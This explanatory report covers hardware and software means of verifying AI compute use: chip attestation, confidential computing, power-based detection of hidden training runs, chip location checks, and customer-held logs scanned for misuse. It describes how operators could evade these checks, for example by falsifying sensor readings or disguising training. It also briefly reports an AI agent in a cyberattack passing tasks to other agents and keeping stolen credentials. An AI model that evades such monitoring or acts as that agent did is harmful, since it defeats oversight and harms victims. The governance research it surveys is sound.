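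A deferred order works only if a replacement exists by the deadline. Otherwise the regulator faces the same choice again, with less credibility. A statute can't create a second cloud or a second model, and exit plans may fail when many banks use them at once. If regulators told every bank to leave Amazon, most of the plans would probably name Microsoft or Google. Each plan may have passed its test because one bank can always find room, but several hundred banks moving in the same month might not, especially while Microsoft is renting capacity from Amazon.

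## Can technical evidence replace the supplier's cooperation?

Journalists and campaign groups cannot use the inspection rights in DORA and the EU AI Act, and even an inspector mostly sees what a company's staff hand over. Researchers and chip makers are therefore developing ways to get evidence from the machines. For example, a chip can sign a statement of which software it is running, and a meter on a power cable can show whether a data centre is training a model. Outsiders could use this evidence to check a company's claims, but only if someone makes the instruments and gives them access.

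### Checking software through the chip

Suppose auditors have approved one version of an AI system, and a patients' group wants to know whether a hospital runs that version. The group could check this through *attestation*, in which the hospital's processor produces a signed statement of the software it has loaded.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the key's signatures.
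2. When the machine starts, the processor computes a *hash* of the software, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It adds each piece of software $s_i$ to a running value, $m_i = H(m_{i-1}, s_i)$, where $H$ is the hash function. The final value is the *measurement*.
3. The group sends the processor a random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor signs the random number and the measurement together.
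5. The group checks that the signature comes from a genuine key, that the random number is its own, and that the measurement equals the value the auditors published.

The random number stops the hospital from replaying an old statement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the same checks to software that helps judge grant applications. If all the checks succeed, the group has good evidence that a genuine processor started with the approved software.

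Attestation does not show what anyone did with the output. A program that transcribes phone calls has the same measurement in a call centre as in an intelligence unit. If Unit 8200 had used attested machines, a monitor could have identified the transcription software, but not whose calls it transcribed. If nobody independent has examined the software, a matching measurement shows only that the software has not changed. Attestation also covers only the machines that the monitor asked about.

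### Proving a result without showing the data

A cloud provider runs the software that manages its customers' machines, so it could normally read their memory even if it promises not to. *Confidential computing* prevents this by having the processor encrypt the customer's memory with keys the provider's software never holds. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the encryption also covers the connection to the AI chips and the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The provider cannot read prompts, answers or model weights even while the machines are processing them.

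The AI chips release the keys for a session only after attestation succeeds. The main processor's signed statement covers the software, while the AI chip's statement covers less. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that for Nvidia's older Hopper chips, the chip's statement confirms that the chip is genuine and in confidential mode.

Microsoft and Google already sell confidential computing on their clouds. It slows a small language model by less than 7% and a large one hardly at all, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

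A provider that uses confidential computing can no longer look at a customer's work, even if a journalist gives it a good reason to. It still has its billing records and emails, which were enough for Microsoft's second review. The customer can also prove a fact about its work without revealing the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how two parties can pool secret information for one agreed purpose. For example, an evaluator could supply test questions and a developer its model, and a program both had approved would run the test and sign the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

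*Attestable Audits* (2025) would add a public log of signed test results, so that later users could check that the model they are using is the one the auditors tested. The same approach might let a second evaluator recheck METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. An agreed program would process the confidential data and release only whether the estimate holds. Anthropic would still choose the input data.

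Developers could also give auditors logs of all the software and data in a training run, with signatures that are hard to fake, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests. Later versions might check the logs automatically and issue a certificate without revealing them. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on such records in 2025. At that time Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. The risk of tampering matters most when the monitor distrusts whoever controls the building, such as Meta or a ministry with its own data centre.

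All these methods need the deployer's consent, and a deployer with something to hide can decline. Attestation gives a monitor leverage only if refusing it has bad consequences for the deployer. The American export rule of November 2026 creates such consequences for data centres that leave suppliers' questions unanswered. A hospital regulator or a lender could likewise attach consequences to a missing attestation.

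### Detecting a training run from its electricity use

Billing records can identify the largest training runs, but the provider holds those records. Power use is a separate source of evidence because training follows a regular cycle, in which thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors built into Nvidia chips to read nine values once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, without looking at any code or data. They trained a classifier on about 1,400 runs, which included training models, running finished ones and unrelated work. The classifier was much less reliable on the hardest of the jobs they had disguised.

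A provider could use this method on its customers without any loss of speed, since a customer that rents chips does not control how the provider reads the sensors. The method is weak against a company that owns its chips, because the company's software reports the readings and the company could falsify them.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and used its readings to identify training in models that their classifier had never seen. Disguising the training slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested four kinds of disguise, and a detector trained on other kinds still caught three of the four at least 99% of the time.

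Both methods require examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current one chip drew while doing only the work its operator had declared, and flagged anything that looked different. The method caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden among ordinary use of a model, typically within three seconds. But it depends on an honest and complete first recording. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor gets constant false alarms and knows something is wrong. If the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor may miss training without any sign of trouble.

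A probe on every chip would be impractical in a large data centre. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested in simulation whether one meter on the building's power supply would be enough. They searched the simulated power use for the rhythm of training, allowing for drift over time. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, far more than an ordinary electricity meter.

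| Where the monitor measures | Evidence | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors inside the chip | About 1,400 runs on nine Nvidia models | 98.2% accuracy, but 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised work | The operator's software reports the readings |
| Power cable of one chip | 930 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy in separating training, finished models and other work | Needs physical access |
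| The same cable, compared with declared work | 23.4 hours of recordings | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours | Needs an honest first recording |
| The building's power supply | Simulation only | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, with 1% false alarms | Other loads with a similar rhythm also set it off |

Small error rates produce many false alarms at scale. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of jobs that were not training. If a provider runs 1,000 jobs and 10 of them are hidden training, the classifier would flag nearly all 10, along with about 30 that are not training. Kimpson's one false alarm in 8.8 hours came from a single chip. At that rate, 60,000 chips would produce about 6,800 false alarms an hour. The monitor would have to combine signals from many chips before acting, and nobody has tested how well that works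 on a real cluster.

Hiding a run from the building's power meter takes much more computing. In the simulations, the strongest disguise escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In separate small training experiments, that disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. If this held for a run that would normally need 60,000 chips, the operator would need about 116,000 to 220,000 to finish in the same time. Avoiding the power meter would therefore make the run stand out more in billing records.

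These methods suit rules about training, such as President Biden's reporting threshold, much better than rules about use. They might show that a ministry is running a finished model, but not that it is using it to select people for arrest. Even the line between training and use may become less helpful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that models increasingly gain ability from extra computing after training, so a rule that counts only training may miss part of what makes a system powerful.

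### Locating a chip

A monitor that knows which chip it is talking to can estimate where the chip is from how quickly it replies. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, relaying Reuters, describes a tool that combines attestation data with the delay in messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes $t$ milliseconds for the round trip limits the distance $d$, in kilometres, to

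$$d \leq 100\,t$$

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A reply in 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is not in Shenzhen. A slow reply proves little, since a busy network also adds delay. Reply times also can't reliably distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, just across a narrow strait.

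Nvidia now offers location checks through Fleet Intelligence, the chip-monitoring software that it requires new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to use. Nvidia first presented the software as an optional tool for finding faults and saving power. Operators install a small program that sends readings to Nvidia's service. Once a day or on request, the service checks the chip's signed measurements against Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or a fail. This attestation covers the chip's firmware and settings, not the model a customer runs. According to Nvidia, it works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so older Hopper chips such as the H100 get monitoring without attestation.

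After the November export rule, Nvidia extended its requirement to use the Fleet Intelligence tool to smaller cloud companies outside the United States, according to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud extra USA*. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* reports that these companies can use the tool to show American export officials which chips they have and where. TecnoAndroid adds that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips by Nvidia's count, about as many as Tencent leases from Oracle in a single deal. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites.

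Operators control much of the technical evidence. By default, they don't have to share a chip's location with Nvidia or the American government, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), and Nvidia has said that regulators who want data would ask the users directly. A campaign group would have to rely on an operator's goodwill or a leak.

A location check also does not show who is using the chip. According to Tom's Hardware, the White House said that China's Moonshot had used Blackwell chips through a facility in Thailand. A location check would have correctly placed those chips in Thailand and raised no alarm.

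Public trade records give outsiders another way to trace chips without help from Nvidia or the operator. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along Southeast Asian trade routes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That is a tiny share of the billions of dollars' worth that American officials believe reached China. C4ADS also linked billions of dollars of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, which suggests that these records are better for exposing a very large buyer than for following individual chips.

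### Several checks at once

Governments that signed a treaty on AI would not trust each other's data centres, so researchers have looked for ways to combine several imperfect checks. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, including security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and human sources such as whistleblowers and staff interviews.

Suppose that each of three checks has a 0.6 chance of catching a violation. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one catches it is

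$$1 - 0.4^3 = 0.94$$

If all three rely on the same signing key, they all fail when somebody compromises it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore favour power meters, which do not require trust in the operator's chips or staff. But human sources can reveal what a meter cannot, such as what Unit 8200 was storing on Microsoft's servers.

| Method | What it can show | Maturity in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
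| Attestation and confidential computing | Which software started on a machine | Deployed |
| Attested safety tests | That an approved test gave a certain result | Tested in a pilot |
| Training detection from built-in sensors | Whether a chip is training a model | Tested on nine chip models |
| Training detection from a chip's power cable | Whether a chip is training a model | Tested on one chip |
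| Training detection from a building's power supply | Whether a data centre is running a large training job | Simulated |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Deployed, and compulsory for some cloud companies |
| Layered verification | Whether a country is keeping to a treaty | Proposed |

Attestation and confidential computing mainly protect customers from their cloud provider, and the location checks now help operators satisfy export officials. None of the deployed tools was built for journalists or campaigners.

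### Customers who keep their own logs

Outsiders can sometimes learn how a customer used a model from the AI company's logs, but many large customers want the company to store nothing. Under *zero data retention*, the company analyses a prompt and its answer and then deletes both. Some customers also want *air-gapped* servers, which have no connection to outside networks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that some companies limit which models their staff may use because they fear developers will train on their trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train on business customers' data by default.

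In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days. It argued that a serious attack may be spread over many sessions and accounts that each look harmless. In one operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys between sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Customers objected to the data retention, as Anthropic had expected.

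In September Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and opened a public beta in November. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans them for signs of sophisticated attacks, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The customer receives a detailed alert and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot see the data behind it. OpenAI is testing a similar system, in which it learns only the category and severity of a problem, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

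The privacy case for this arrangement is strong. A bank's prompts may contain information that could move a share price, and a law firm's may contain its clients' secrets. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many firms work under strict rules on who may see such material and already have trained staff to review it. A firm that lets another company store its data also has to notify its customers and change its contracts. Most of the people in those files have done nothing wrong, and each additional copy increases the risk of theft.

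Sending the detailed alert to the customer works well if the customer is the victim, such as a bank that wants to know somebody has stolen its password. But if the customer is the wrongdoer, the wrongdoer gets the details. Anthropic could ask questions after receiving its own alert, but it would have to rely on the customer's answers. Anthropic's staff also have nothing to leak, because they never see the conversations.

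Anthropic says the scans also look for particular dangers, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. A ministry that used Claude to sort transcripts of intercepted calls might not be flagged. Anthropic has not said what length of time each scan covers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge how much a scan would miss.

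A regulator may still be better off than under zero retention, because the customer has to keep 30 days of records. A bank supervisor could demand those records from the bank, whereas nobody can retrieve deleted prompts. The law can also limit a customer's privacy. OpenAI must report child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images it flags as possible cases for human review, even for customers with zero retention. Lawmakers could create other exceptions, though each would expose some innocent customers to review.

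OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts from OpenAI even while its model processes them. OpenAI could then tell a monitor little more than a cloud provider that rents out confidential machines could. Attestation could prove that the misuse scanner ran on every conversation, but neither company offers outsiders such a proof in its announcement.

### Who holds the keys

A monitor that uses attestation to avoid trusting a cloud provider has to trust the chip maker instead. Nvidia puts the signing keys in its AI chips, sets the reference values and runs the service that checks the chips' measurements against them. In a confidential machine, the main processor's maker, such as Intel, signs for the software. Each manufacturer signs for a different part, so neither checks the other's, and a flaw in either can undermine the result.

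Nvidia also earns money from the data centres that it checks. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's facilities and "counted every one" of its chips there, but outsiders cannot repeat the count. Nvidia promised in December 2025 to visit the facilities again, but in November 2026 it would not say whether it had, Infobae reports.

A deployer can often move to another cloud, but only Nvidia's keys can authenticate an Nvidia chip. A monitor that relies on this authentication instead of the cloud provider's cooperation therefore still depends on a single supplier, and Nvidia would be harder to replace than most cloud providers.

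Monitors would depend less on Nvidia if several parties could verify its chips. Nvidia has published the code of the program that operators install, so anyone can see what it collects. If the certificates and reference values were public too, a regulator, a university and an evaluator could each check a chip's signature without asking Nvidia. They would still need independent experts to examine the firmware behind the reference values, and Nvidia would still make the keys.

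A power probe can check a chip's activity without relying on those keys. If the chip's signed statement indicates that it is only answering users' questions but the probe detects training, the monitor knows that something is wrong. Kimpson's probe worked without Nvidia's help, but it has to be inside the operator's building, so a monitor would need the backing of a law, a lender or a contract to get it there.
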